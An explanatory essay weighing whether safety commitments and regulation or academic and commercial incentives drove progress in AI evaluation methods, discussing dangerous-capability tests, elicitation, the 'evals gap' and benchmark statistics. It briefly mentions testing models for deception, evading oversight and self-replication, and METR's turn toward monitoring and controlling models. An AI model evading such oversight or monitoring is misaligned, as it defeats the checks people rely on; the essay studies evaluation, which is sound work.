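# Did governance demand or research incentives drive advances in AI evaluation methods?

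## What is being asked and how it could be answered

AI evaluation is the measurement of what an artificial intelligence system can do and how it tends to behave. For decades, the main users of the results were researchers comparing systems and companies buying or selling them. In 2023, developers of the most capable models began publishing policies that tied their safeguards to test results. The European Union and California have since written evaluation into law. A test result can now oblige a company to delay a release or guard a model more closely.

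Many researchers doubt that the tests are reliable enough for this use. *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), an essay from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, called evaluation "much more an art than a science". It cited a finding that small changes in the formatting of a prompt could shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described research into metrics for AI capabilities and impacts as "immature and fragmented". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats a weak test as a scientific problem when academics use it to compare systems, and as a governance failure when someone bases a safety or regulatory claim on it.

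Defenders concede much of this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, accepts that AI risk management is in its infancy. He argues that companies should still adopt rough if-then commitments now, promising that named safeguards will be in place if a model has a named capability, and revise them as they learn, much as they do with products. If everyone waits for settled science, he argues, the science may take too long to mature. He is responding both to people who would delay AI development until risk management matures and to people who would delay regulation until then. He had already written in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that more attention to such commitments would bring a mature framework sooner. In another paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024),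 he also conceded that most evaluations use tasks much easier than those that would signal a catastrophic risk. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose commitments he discusses.

His reply assumes that using evaluations to govern makes the methods better. Evidence that the methods have improved does not show this, because academics who want publications and companies that want better products might have improved them anyway. If they would have done so, policymakers have less reason to accept immature tests now in the hope of better ones later.

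Some critics would not be satisfied even if the claim were true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no amount of practice under the current approach will remove certain limits. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but failing the test is only weak evidence that it is unable. Barnett and Thiergart agree that running evaluations advances the science of evaluation, but this does not settle whether governance demand drove the advances, because researchers with no interest in policy also run evaluations.

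### The terms

An evaluation method is a way of measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do. It includes the tasks, the scoring, the statistics and the inference someone draws from the score.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. ImageNet, a classic example, is a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers show a system the pictures and count how many it labels correctly. SWE-bench, a more recent example, is a set of programming problems from real software projects.

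A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. An evaluator might give a model a program with a security flaw and see whether it can write a working attack. Such a test can also be a benchmark if its tasks and scoring are fixed.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025.

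Each framework is based on at least one threat model, an account of who could cause which harm, by which steps, and where an AI system would help. In one example, a person with undergraduate science training uses a chatbot to work through the stages of obtaining and releasing a known pathogen. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a framework or rule requires a response. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer uses the threat model to set the threshold, and then needs an evaluation to find out whether a given model has crossed it.

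Dangerous capability evaluation is a small part of AI evaluation. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers by aim, method and research culture. They placed 72 in the benchmarking tradition and only 13 in the safety-focused tradition that its practitioners call "evals". They chose the papers for variety, so these figures don't measure each tradition's share of the field. Still, much evaluation work is done without regulators in mind, and anyone who credits governance with an advance has to explain why that work would not have produced it.

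### Five kinds of advance

"Better evaluation" can mean several different things, and they need not have the same cause.

One kind of advance is a new task that measures something nobody measured before. Existing benchmarks leave plenty of room for such tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Evaluators had done some work on these subjects outside those benchmarks, such as a 2023 examination, cited by Burden and colleagues, of whether language models could replicate themselves.

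Repairing faulty tasks adds no new subject to the field, but it makes existing scores more meaningful. Test sets contain wrong answer keys, and their questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre review about 100 critiques and list both faults among many others.

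Better statistics help evaluators tell a real difference from noise. Apollo Research wanted evaluators to be able to state, with a given probability of error, that a model was above a permitted threshold. Government now produces this sort of work too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites a technical report on statistical models for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

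Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking tasks. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who stopped at the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

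The remaining kind of advance is a rule that links a score to a decision, for example that a developer must add a named safeguard once a model passes a stated mark. These rules need separate treatment because they have little use unless someone intends to base decisions on them. Anyone who counts many of them among the advances will therefore find, almost by definition, that governance drove the progress. New tasks, repairs, statistics and elicitation are a fairer test because researchers and companies want them for their own reasons.

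### Governance demand and research incentives

Governance demand is the need for measurements that comes from a law, a public commitment or an official decision that depends on the result. Some of these put more pressure on evaluators than others.

Binding law is the plainest form of governance demand. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" to evaluate their models to identify and reduce systemic risks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess capability thresholds. Voluntary commitments are not enforceable in court but can be more specific about method. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* also commits them to improving their measurement methods, by continually investing in their ability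 to assess risks and define thresholds.

Laws can also influence evaluation research before they are passed. In January 2024, Apollo Research argued for a more rigorous science of evaluations partly because future laws might tie risk thresholds to specific tests, and companies might then challenge the resulting decisions in court. Governments also sometimes build tests themselves instead of requiring them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) names two young efforts of this kind: Inspect, a testing platform from what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and ARIA, a NIST pilot.

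Research incentives are rewards for measuring that do not depend on any such decision. Academic credit is one, and Apollo Research itself observes that academics produced most of the benchmarks that drove machine learning forward. Product needs are another. *More than Marketing?* (2024) traces benchmarks to buyers of computer hardware who had to choose among a growing number of machines. Sellers care about scores too. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Capability research is a third incentive, because people trying to improve a system need to know quickly whether the last change helped.

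An evaluator's employer is a poor guide to whether governance demand or research incentives drive their work. Burden and colleagues classify evaluators by motive, so a company employee or a regulator's scientist who seeks scientific understanding counts as a researcher. Organisations founded to measure risk, such as METR and Apollo Research, are harder to place. No law created them, yet much of their work makes sense only if somebody will eventually act on the results.

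### Four tests of cause

Statements by a method's builders about what it was for are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to shape for an audience. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of researchers in language technology, describes how metrics became a key condition of funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Anyone who needed that money had a reason to describe their work in terms of metrics, whatever had drawn them to it. Companies have audiences too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, collects statements in which AI developers describe their safety work as science, and notes that they often present the results in the style of scientific papers. These statements may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of why the work happened.

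The source of funding is harder to embellish, but it can mislead about motive. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA turned to shared tasks with common scoring in the late 1980s because its staff needed to judge whether the research they funded was making progress. Because the money was public and an official decision depended on the scores, this could look like governance demand. But the decision was about which research to support, not what companies could build or release, so this was government-funded capability research. The opposite mistake is possible inside AI companies, where product revenue can pay for tests that a safety framework requires.

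Dates give a third line of evidence, because a method that existed before a rule can hardly have been a response to it. But people may have developed the method because they expected the rule, which is the motive Apollo Research described. Dates also cannot rule out a common cause of both the rule and the method. Eriksson and colleagues report a survey in which roughly 46% of the AI safety benchmarks identified came from 2023. The first frontier safety framework appeared that year, but it was also the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, which gave academics, companies and governments a reason to pay attention at the same time.

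Most people who ask what caused a method want to know whether someone else would soon have built it anyway. A method's purpose, funding and dates are useful mainly as clues to this. Better clues are an independent group that was already close to the same result, or a neighbouring subject where the same method appeared without any rule requiring it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so people are tempted to assume whatever they already believed. It is also unclear what counts as "soon". Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, so a test that would have arrived anyway, but two years later, might have been too late to inform the decision that needed it.

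### Creating a method, or doing something else to it

Governance demand might create a method that would not otherwise exist, or it might select one of several candidates, repair a faulty one, or spread one that few people use. The defenders' reply seems to claim that governance created methods, but most of it would still hold if governance only selected, repaired, or spread them.

The history of benchmarking shows that a method can exist long before it becomes standard. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of shared-task testing in his 1959 doctoral thesis. Fred Jelinek of IBM championed them again in the mid-1980s, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) says the approach spread through speech recognition and machine translation with DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data. DARPA had the authority and money to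 make the method standard some thirty years after the idea appeared.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a retrospective by an advocate of Anthropic's policy, describes the aims of frontier safety frameworks in similar terms. There was already a lot of interest in testing for dangerous capabilities, it says, and the hope was that such policies would increase efforts to tie those capabilities to threat models. Car safety offers a precedent for revising what testers measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the notion of a car's "crashworthiness" widened in Europe to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. However, a rule can bring a bad test into general use as easily as a good one.

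The evidence can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a university group publishes 300 questions on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, five months after several developers promised to test for biological risks. The group writes that regulators need to know whether AI models could help amateurs handle dangerous microbes. The timing and stated purpose suggest that governance demand drove the work. But a firm that sells laboratory software paid for it, and a rival group building a laboratory assistant had nearly finished a similar set, which suggests that research incentives drove it.

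Now suppose that a government institute checks the questions and corrects 40 wrong answers, and that three developers adopt the corrected set because their frameworks call for such a test. Governance demand would then have led to the corrections and to wider use of the method, though it probably did not lead to the method's creation. Whether it deserves credit for the corrections depends on whether paying users of the laboratory assistant would have found the same errors within a year.

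## The view that commitments and regulation drove the advances

The case for crediting governance with better evaluation methods goes back to September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI developers adopt responsible scaling policies, the original name for frontier safety frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked developers to specify what observations would show that a model was too dangerous, what protections were needed, how models would be tested, how the company would respond if a model crossed the limit (including by pausing development until the protections improved), and how outsiders could check that the company had kept its commitments.

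METR presented these policies partly as practice for regulation. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within months, that outsiders would compare and stress-test the policies, and that developers would sort out the practical problems by running the tests. Regulators could later draw on these practices and hire the people who had worked on them. But METR also wrote that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

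Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, made the argument about evaluation more explicit in his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He argued that an if-then commitment gives evaluation designers a "clear, action-relevant goal" of finding out whether a model is close to a named capability. His example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

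Once designers have that goal, they can judge tests by how close they come to it. The ideal experiment would ask such people to make the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could responsibly run it. A feasible version gives participants harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. This is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. Another approach has novices message a human expert on Slack instead of the model, to find out where they get stuck. Designers can then turn the transcripts into automated tests. The cheapest approach is to ask the model questions about chemistry or biology, which was also the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote.

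Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to define the "if" half of these commitments more exactly. He looked for capabilities that had a plausible threat model, might emerge relatively soon and would be hard to guard against. They also had to carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He wanted each description to be precise enough to guide the design of the hardest feasible test, and he expected evaluations to become better designed as companies and government institutes "build, run, and learn from them".

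### The mechanism step by step

Neither METR nor Karnofsky sets out the whole mechanism in one place. Put together, their papers imply roughly this sequence:

1. A company makes an if-then commitment, which it cannot keep without a test for the capability.
2. If the test is weak, people inside or outside the company notice, and the weakness costs the company something. A false alarm could delay a release for no reason, and a missed danger could lead to serious harm.
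3. The company therefore spends money and staff time on a better test.
4. It publishes the method, and other companies copy it.
5. Regulators write the proven method into standards and law.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Companies seem to look for tests once they start drafting a commitment. Painter (2025), speaking as METR's policy director, reported in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that companies often ask which evaluations and outside evaluators they could use for each threshold. They also ask whether the tests measure what a model adds beyond an ordinary internet search. A company that only wanted to sell a better assistant would have little reason to ask this about biological weapons. Painter's team advises companies on these policies, so he knows what they ask, but he also has a professional interest in the policies mattering.

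However, a commitment creates demand for a test, not necessarily a good one. In his December paper, Karnofsky quotes thresholds with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot to the tester's judgment. Easy tests are also adequate while models fail them, because a model that cannot answer questions about pathogens is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so the pressure for harder tests begins when models pass the easy ones.

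By February 2025, Painter thought that evaluators were reaching this point. METR had built a set of AI research tasks designed to take skilled people eight hours, and models already did about as well as people did in their first two hours. He said that difficult tasks were becoming harder to make, and he had the impression that people testing for biological risks were turning to laboratory trials. This is what the mechanism predicts, but academics also replace benchmarks that models have mastered, so harder tests aren't by themselves evidence that commitments were the cause.

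Outsiders may also notice weak tests less often than the mechanism requires. METR's 2023 proposal relied on third parties to criticise the policies. Some did, and Painter cites a METR colleague's critique of OpenAI's biological evaluations. But he worried that companies would publish detailed results that nobody read, because there was no community of technically skilled outsiders to check them. He added that system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, can easily become exploratory accounts of what the model can do. To support a claim of safety, testers would need to show that they had kept making the tests harder until the model failed.

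A company also has more commercial reason to fix false alarms in its tests than missed dangers, although missed dangers are the main reason for having the commitments. A false alarm can delay a product for months, and the company feels the loss immediately. When a test misses a danger, the release goes ahead and the company may never bear the consequences.

There is better evidence that commitments lead companies to invest, but most of it concerns safeguards. Painter says he has seen companies put staff, attention and money into information security and safety measures because of these policies, and he doesn't think they would have done so otherwise. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, red teaming and interpretability teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for its next level of safeguards. Red teaming, in which people attack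 a system to find its weaknesses, is a kind of testing, but Anthropic did not mention the teams that measure dangerous capabilities. It is therefore an extrapolation to conclude that commitments did as much for evaluation as for security.

A company's commitment may create the need for a better test that someone else pays to build. METR, for example, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models.

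The policies have spread widely, and METR reports that four more companies have joined the Seoul commitments since the summit. The clearest example of technical content spreading with them is again in security, where Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Evaluation methods are harder to copy. Designers try to keep their tasks off the public web so that the answers don't end up in training data. Karnofsky also mentions ongoing experiments in which human experts take the model's role, but the people running them could not share the details publicly. A company that developed an excellent test for weapons risks could have good reason to tell few people how it works.

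Some of the expertise has reached regulators, as METR hoped. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. In Karnofsky's example timeline, one or two years of voluntary practice would lead to standards and audits, and then to regulation once the methods had matured. Events have not followed that order. EU legislators required evaluation of "high impact capabilities" before anyone had specified what those capabilities were. Governments also took an interest from the beginning. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's advocacy of such policies, though it attributed its own policy of September 2023 to its belief that they were key to managing risk.

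### The evals gap

The main objection came from Apollo Research, which builds these tests and wants governments to use them. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), it argued that the number and quality of evaluations needed for rigorous safety claims could outpace the supply. Some frameworks already called for tests that did not exist or were too immature to give robust evidence. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic was still defining the thresholds that would trigger the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-4, so Apollo Research inferred that a full set of tests for that level could not yet exist.

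The tests that did exist covered few of the ways harm might occur. Apollo Research reported a consensus on this among the developers, academics and officials it had spoken to, though it had not interviewed them systematically. Apollo also reported that after testing OpenAI's o1-preview model, its staff struggled to draw clear conclusions or make concrete recommendations, partly because the relevant thresholds were poorly defined and partly because they could not be sure they had obtained the model's best performance.

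Apollo Research attributed the gap between the tests needed and those available largely to weak incentives. A small research team can spend months building a good set of tests, and running them may be only about 10% of the work. A company can therefore keep a promise to run evaluations without anyone funding most of the work of creating them. Because most of the field relied on voluntary commitments, Apollo Research judged that there was little incentive to build tests or pay others to build them. It expected the gap to widen without further action, since more capable models need more tests and more complex ones. It wanted funders to pay for building tests as well as running them, and for research into the science behind them. It also wanted market incentives strong enough for more organisations to specialise in the work.

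If commitments drive progress, tests should be scarce at first, because the commitments come before the tests. Apollo Research doubted that the supply of tests would catch up under voluntary commitments, but it agreed that stronger incentives would produce more of them. Its evidence therefore counts against the claim that voluntary commitments had driven much progress by late 2024, but it doesn't rule out that binding rules or better funding would.

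Karnofsky and Apollo Research disagreed more deeply about what happens as the stakes rise. Karnofsky expected people to improve the tests by using them for real decisions. Apollo Research expected that developers facing costly delays might attack the tests and question their legitimacy, so it wanted good tests in place before the decisions became that costly.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in 2026 after he had joined Anthropic, Karnofsky responds to the complaint that voluntary promises are too weak. He argues that a company that has publicly called something a standard for safe development will work to meet it because falling short would be embarrassing, so the pressure never depended on commitments being ironclad. His best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), which he believes would be weaker without the policy.

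This answers Apollo Research only in part. Embarrassment works best when outsiders can see the failure. Anyone with access to a public model can try to jailbreak it, but few people can tell whether a company's biological tests would have missed a dangerous model. A company might feel more pressure to improve its measurements if it promised specific ones, such as a laboratory trial by a certain date. Karnofsky also looked beyond voluntary pressure, writing in 2024 that the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said he had always expected the commitments to work through government policy.

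### A claim about the past and a bet on the future

In 2023 and 2024, METR and Karnofsky mostly offered a plausible mechanism by which high stakes would improve evaluation methods. A mechanism can support that prediction, but showing that high stakes have already improved methods requires examples of methods that improved because a decision depended on them. METR and Karnofsky could hardly have offered more at the time, since, as Karnofsky noted, there had been little discussion of the ideas before late 2023.

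Very little depended on the tests in that first year. Apollo Research observed in November 2024 that most models did not seem capable enough to trigger burdensome consequences. OpenAI had rated o1-preview "medium" for weapons and persuasion risks, which allowed its release under the company's framework. Anthropic had placed its Claude 3 models one level below the point at which its most demanding safeguards began. Progress in this period, or the lack of it, is therefore weak evidence for or against the mechanism. Anthropic did not activate the next level of safeguards until May 2025, so evidence from after that date is more informative.

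Even a good record at low stakes would not show what will happen at high stakes. People who count on future progress assume that developers will respond to unwelcome results mainly by improving the tests, and that evaluators can keep making harder tests. Apollo Research questioned the first assumption and Painter questioned the second.

### What other industries suggest

Supporters of this view can also point to industries in which testing matured after governments took it up. Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI evaluation needs metrics that reflect real-world performance, repeated refinement of those metrics, and investment in institutions. They illustrate refinement with the thermometer. When early thermometers disagreed, people learned that they needed a more reliable liquid, and trying to calibrate the instruments taught them more about temperature. Similarly, an AI developer might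 find after release that users misunderstand code that works, and could then start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs.

This kind of refinement costs money. Running Stanford's HELM, a broad set of language model tests, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of processing on specialised chips. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours.

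Car safety is this view's best evidence for the power of regulation. After the United States passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, a federal agency began measuring cars regularly and eventually had millions of defective vehicles and tyres recalled. Ralph Nader, who had campaigned for the law, gave much of the credit for the lives saved to the enforcement of government standards. He was not a neutral judge, but the law did create an agency whose job was to keep measuring cars.

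Their food safety example helps the argument less. They link the US Food and Drug Administration, and the 1938 law they say created it, to Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad" experiments, in which volunteers ate suspect chemicals. But Wiley began those experiments in 1902 as a Department of Agriculture chemist, so public money helped to produce the method decades before the law.

Weidinger and colleagues call for investment, shared tools and feedback from real use. They do not argue that a test will improve if serious consequences depend on it. The feedback they want is also hardest to get for the risks that if-then commitments cover. Car regulators can learn from thousands of crashes. American health officials found a heart problem in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination because people reported side effects to a national database. Nobody can check a bioweapons evaluation against a record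 of AI-assisted attacks, so its designers have to refine it against substitutes such as laboratory trials. The comparison with other industries therefore better supports evaluation in areas such as medicine or education, where failures happen often enough to be counted.

### How METR's position has changed

Apollo Research does not appear to have withdrawn its argument, but METR has changed its emphasis. In January 2025, METR argued that testing models before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public has access to them. A month later, Painter said that companies would have to rely less on showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability and more on showing that they can monitor and control the model. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) listed capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring as its main lines of work, and described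 advising companies on their safety policies as one of several "opportunistic" projects.

METR then tried a different kind of assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR still wants its results to inform decisions by companies and governments, and its change of course fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would learn from practice. But part of what METR learned was to depend less on the capability tests at the centre of its 2023 proposal.

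The shortage of tests has also continued. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR said in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that it now had to build much longer ones to keep up with the models.

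## The view that academic, commercial and capability research drove them

Researchers and companies were building tests, finding faults in them and arguing about how to score them long before any AI developer promised to act on a dangerous result. Academics, buyers and developers all gain from better tests, whatever governments do with the results. On this view, those incentives are enough to explain the recent advances, and the work would have continued without safety frameworks or laws.

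### Publication

Academic reviewers in language technology reward high benchmark scores. The 26 researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* said better scores are the only results reviewers accept without further argument. One complained that the typical paper has to "get another 2%" and earn the boldface entry in the results table.

This pressure makes benchmarks obsolete, which creates openings for people who build new ones. Researchers spent about 20 years improving their scores at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, but the participants said models now master most new benchmarks within a few years, or even months. They also said building datasets, once low-status work, had gained respect. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

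In *Measuring what Matters*, a paper on that track, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined what this system produces. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for language model benchmarks. A language model screened the 2,189 results, and 29 experts narrowed the remainder to 445 papers that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The experts then recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

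The number of benchmarks in the sample rose every year, including the years before the first frontier safety framework. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of the term "language model", which was one of the search terms. Still, academics were clearly producing tests in large numbers without waiting for anyone to commit to using them.

The quality was less impressive. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from convenient sources, which can distort the result. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward ones. Only about half the papers offered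 any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately well.

Academic publishing therefore rewards people for making tests, with much less regard for whether the tests are good, but it also rewards people for criticising weak tests. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* criticised the construct validity of famous benchmarks in 2021, two years before the first frontier safety framework. It repeated an older complaint that machine learning researchers had competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms without visibly affecting botany or mycology. Academics have continued this work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas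 from psychological testing to 56 benchmarks: a test's scores should agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and should not track those of tests of something else.

The dates support the view that concern about validity came from within research. The evidence on motive is more mixed by 2025. Bean and colleagues' team included someone from the UK AI Security Institute, and they list policy that lacks robust evidence among the harms of poor benchmarks. But they addressed their recommendations to benchmark designers in general, and most of the faults they found would matter just as much to a scientist with no interest in regulation.

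### Buyers and product teams

Starting in 1962, the Auerbach Corporation's reports compared computers on standard tasks, giving buyers one of the early benchmarks. By 1976, the US government was using sets of mock programs to help choose its computers. *More than Marketing?* notes that public buyers had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private buyers could settle for cheaper, less rigorous comparisons.

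The same study looked at how people choose between AI models today. In September 2024, its researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States by video call. Eight worked in product roles, eight in research and three in policy, and they included a nurse, a venture capitalist and several engineers. The researchers asked what benchmarks were for, how people chose them and whether people were satisfied with them, then sorted the transcripts by theme.

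Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about how much a better score mattered. In academic research, a higher score often counted as success in itself. People in product and policy roles usually wanted more evidence before making an important decision. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. He also thought many questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, were irrelevant or wrong.

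Several participants had responded by building better tests. An engineer was writing benchmarks for specific industrial uses because public ones did not reflect what customers did. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. Another participant wrote safety tests based on his company's own policy, which no public benchmark covered. Others did not use benchmarks. A chief technology officer said his company checked its models by hand because the differences that mattered were too subtle for automated scoring to detect.

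This study is good evidence that commercial needs lead people to improve tests without a rule requiring it. It cannot show how often this happens, since the researchers recruited the 19 participants through professional networks, social media and personal recommendations, and nearly all were men. Companies may also never share the tests they build for their own products, in which case those tests do little for evaluation as a field.

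Commercial users and safety regulators also need different things from a score. A buyer choosing between two models only has to know which is better, while a company with a capability threshold has to know whether a particular model is above it, regardless of how rivals perform. A policy researcher in the study said that benchmarks meant to inform policy have to capture absolute capabilities, which he found much harder to assess than relative ones. Commercial demand could therefore produce excellent rankings without the measurement that a safety framework needs.

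More recent commercial work is harder to assign to one cause. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. Customers, rival developers and regulators would all benefit from trustworthy results.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with a US government centre at NIST. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it contains 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions might be dangerous.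 Scale's head of policy described the benchmark as another tool for the government to assess AI risk. Because Scale built DualChem with a government partner and a government use in mind, it is weak evidence that the market would have produced such a test by itself.

### Steering a model's development

Model developers need measurements more often than anyone else, because they have to check every change to the training data, the training method or the instructions a model receives. Tests such as SWE-bench, which covers coding, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, measure skills that developers are trying to improve.

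In interviews for *More than Marketing?*, a research scientist described colleagues noticing that a score had fallen, looking for the reason and discovering that they had made a mistake or tried something too aggressive. Sometimes someone had to work late to swap in a different checkpoint, a saved version of the model, before release. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Good results had less influence, because a high score did not guarantee that anyone would use the model.

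A developer who acts on scores like this has a direct interest in their quality, even without a safety framework. A noisy test might lead a team to abandon a useful change or keep a harmful one. A test whose answers have leaked into the training data will show improvement that customers never see. Developers are also well placed to find such problems because they have the models, the computing power and the results of many earlier runs.

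This incentive is strongest for skills that a company wants its models to have. It gives a developer much less reason to test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, unless the same test also measures something useful, such as knowledge of laboratory methods. A developer comparing two versions of a model can also tolerate a test that underestimates both by the same amount, but for a safety decision that underestimate could be the most important error.

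### How error bars reached language model tests

Statistics offer a good test of this view, because all of these users need to know whether a difference in scores is real. Suppose a model solves 166 of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark, a score of 33.2%. The evaluator can treat those tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how much scores would typically vary from draw to draw. If the model either passes or fails each task, the formula is:

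SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In this formula, p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Multiplying 0.332 by 0.668 gives 0.2218, and dividing by 500 gives 0.00044. The square root is the standard error, 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.1 points, so the evaluator can report a score of 33.2% with a likely range of roughly 29% to 37%.

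Suppose a rival model solves 190 of the same tasks, or 38%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5.9 points, so the rival's 4.8-point lead could be noise. But both models probably found many of the same tasks hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the models task by task to take advantage of this. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the margin falls to about 4.2 points without any extra tests, and the rival's lead becomes statistically significant.

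Miller, who worked at Anthropic, also showed how evaluators can be overconfident. Some benchmarks have many questions about the same passage of text, so one misread passage can lead to several wrong answers. The 9,622 questions in DROP, a reading test, fall into only 588 related groups. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for an Anthropic model was three times as large as the simple formula suggested. HumanEval, a well-known coding test, has 164 questions, but under Miller's assumptions a benchmark would need about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

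The reasons Miller gave fit the research view. His opening example is a choice between two fictional models to deploy. He wanted researchers to be able to compare models, prompts and training settings, and to think of evaluations as experiments "rather than a series of contests to produce the largest number". Anthropic already had a policy that depended on test results, so it had other uses for better statistics, but Miller did not present his methods as a way to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

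Others had applied such methods to language models before Miller. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for comparing test results, credits a 2020 study showing that many standard test sets in language research were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed. Miller mentions Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the better of two answers and the ratings are reported with confidence intervals. He also mentions Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, which gave simple confidence intervals for many tests. Meta used the formula for pass-or-fail tests even on tests that award partial credit, where it usually overstates the uncertainty.

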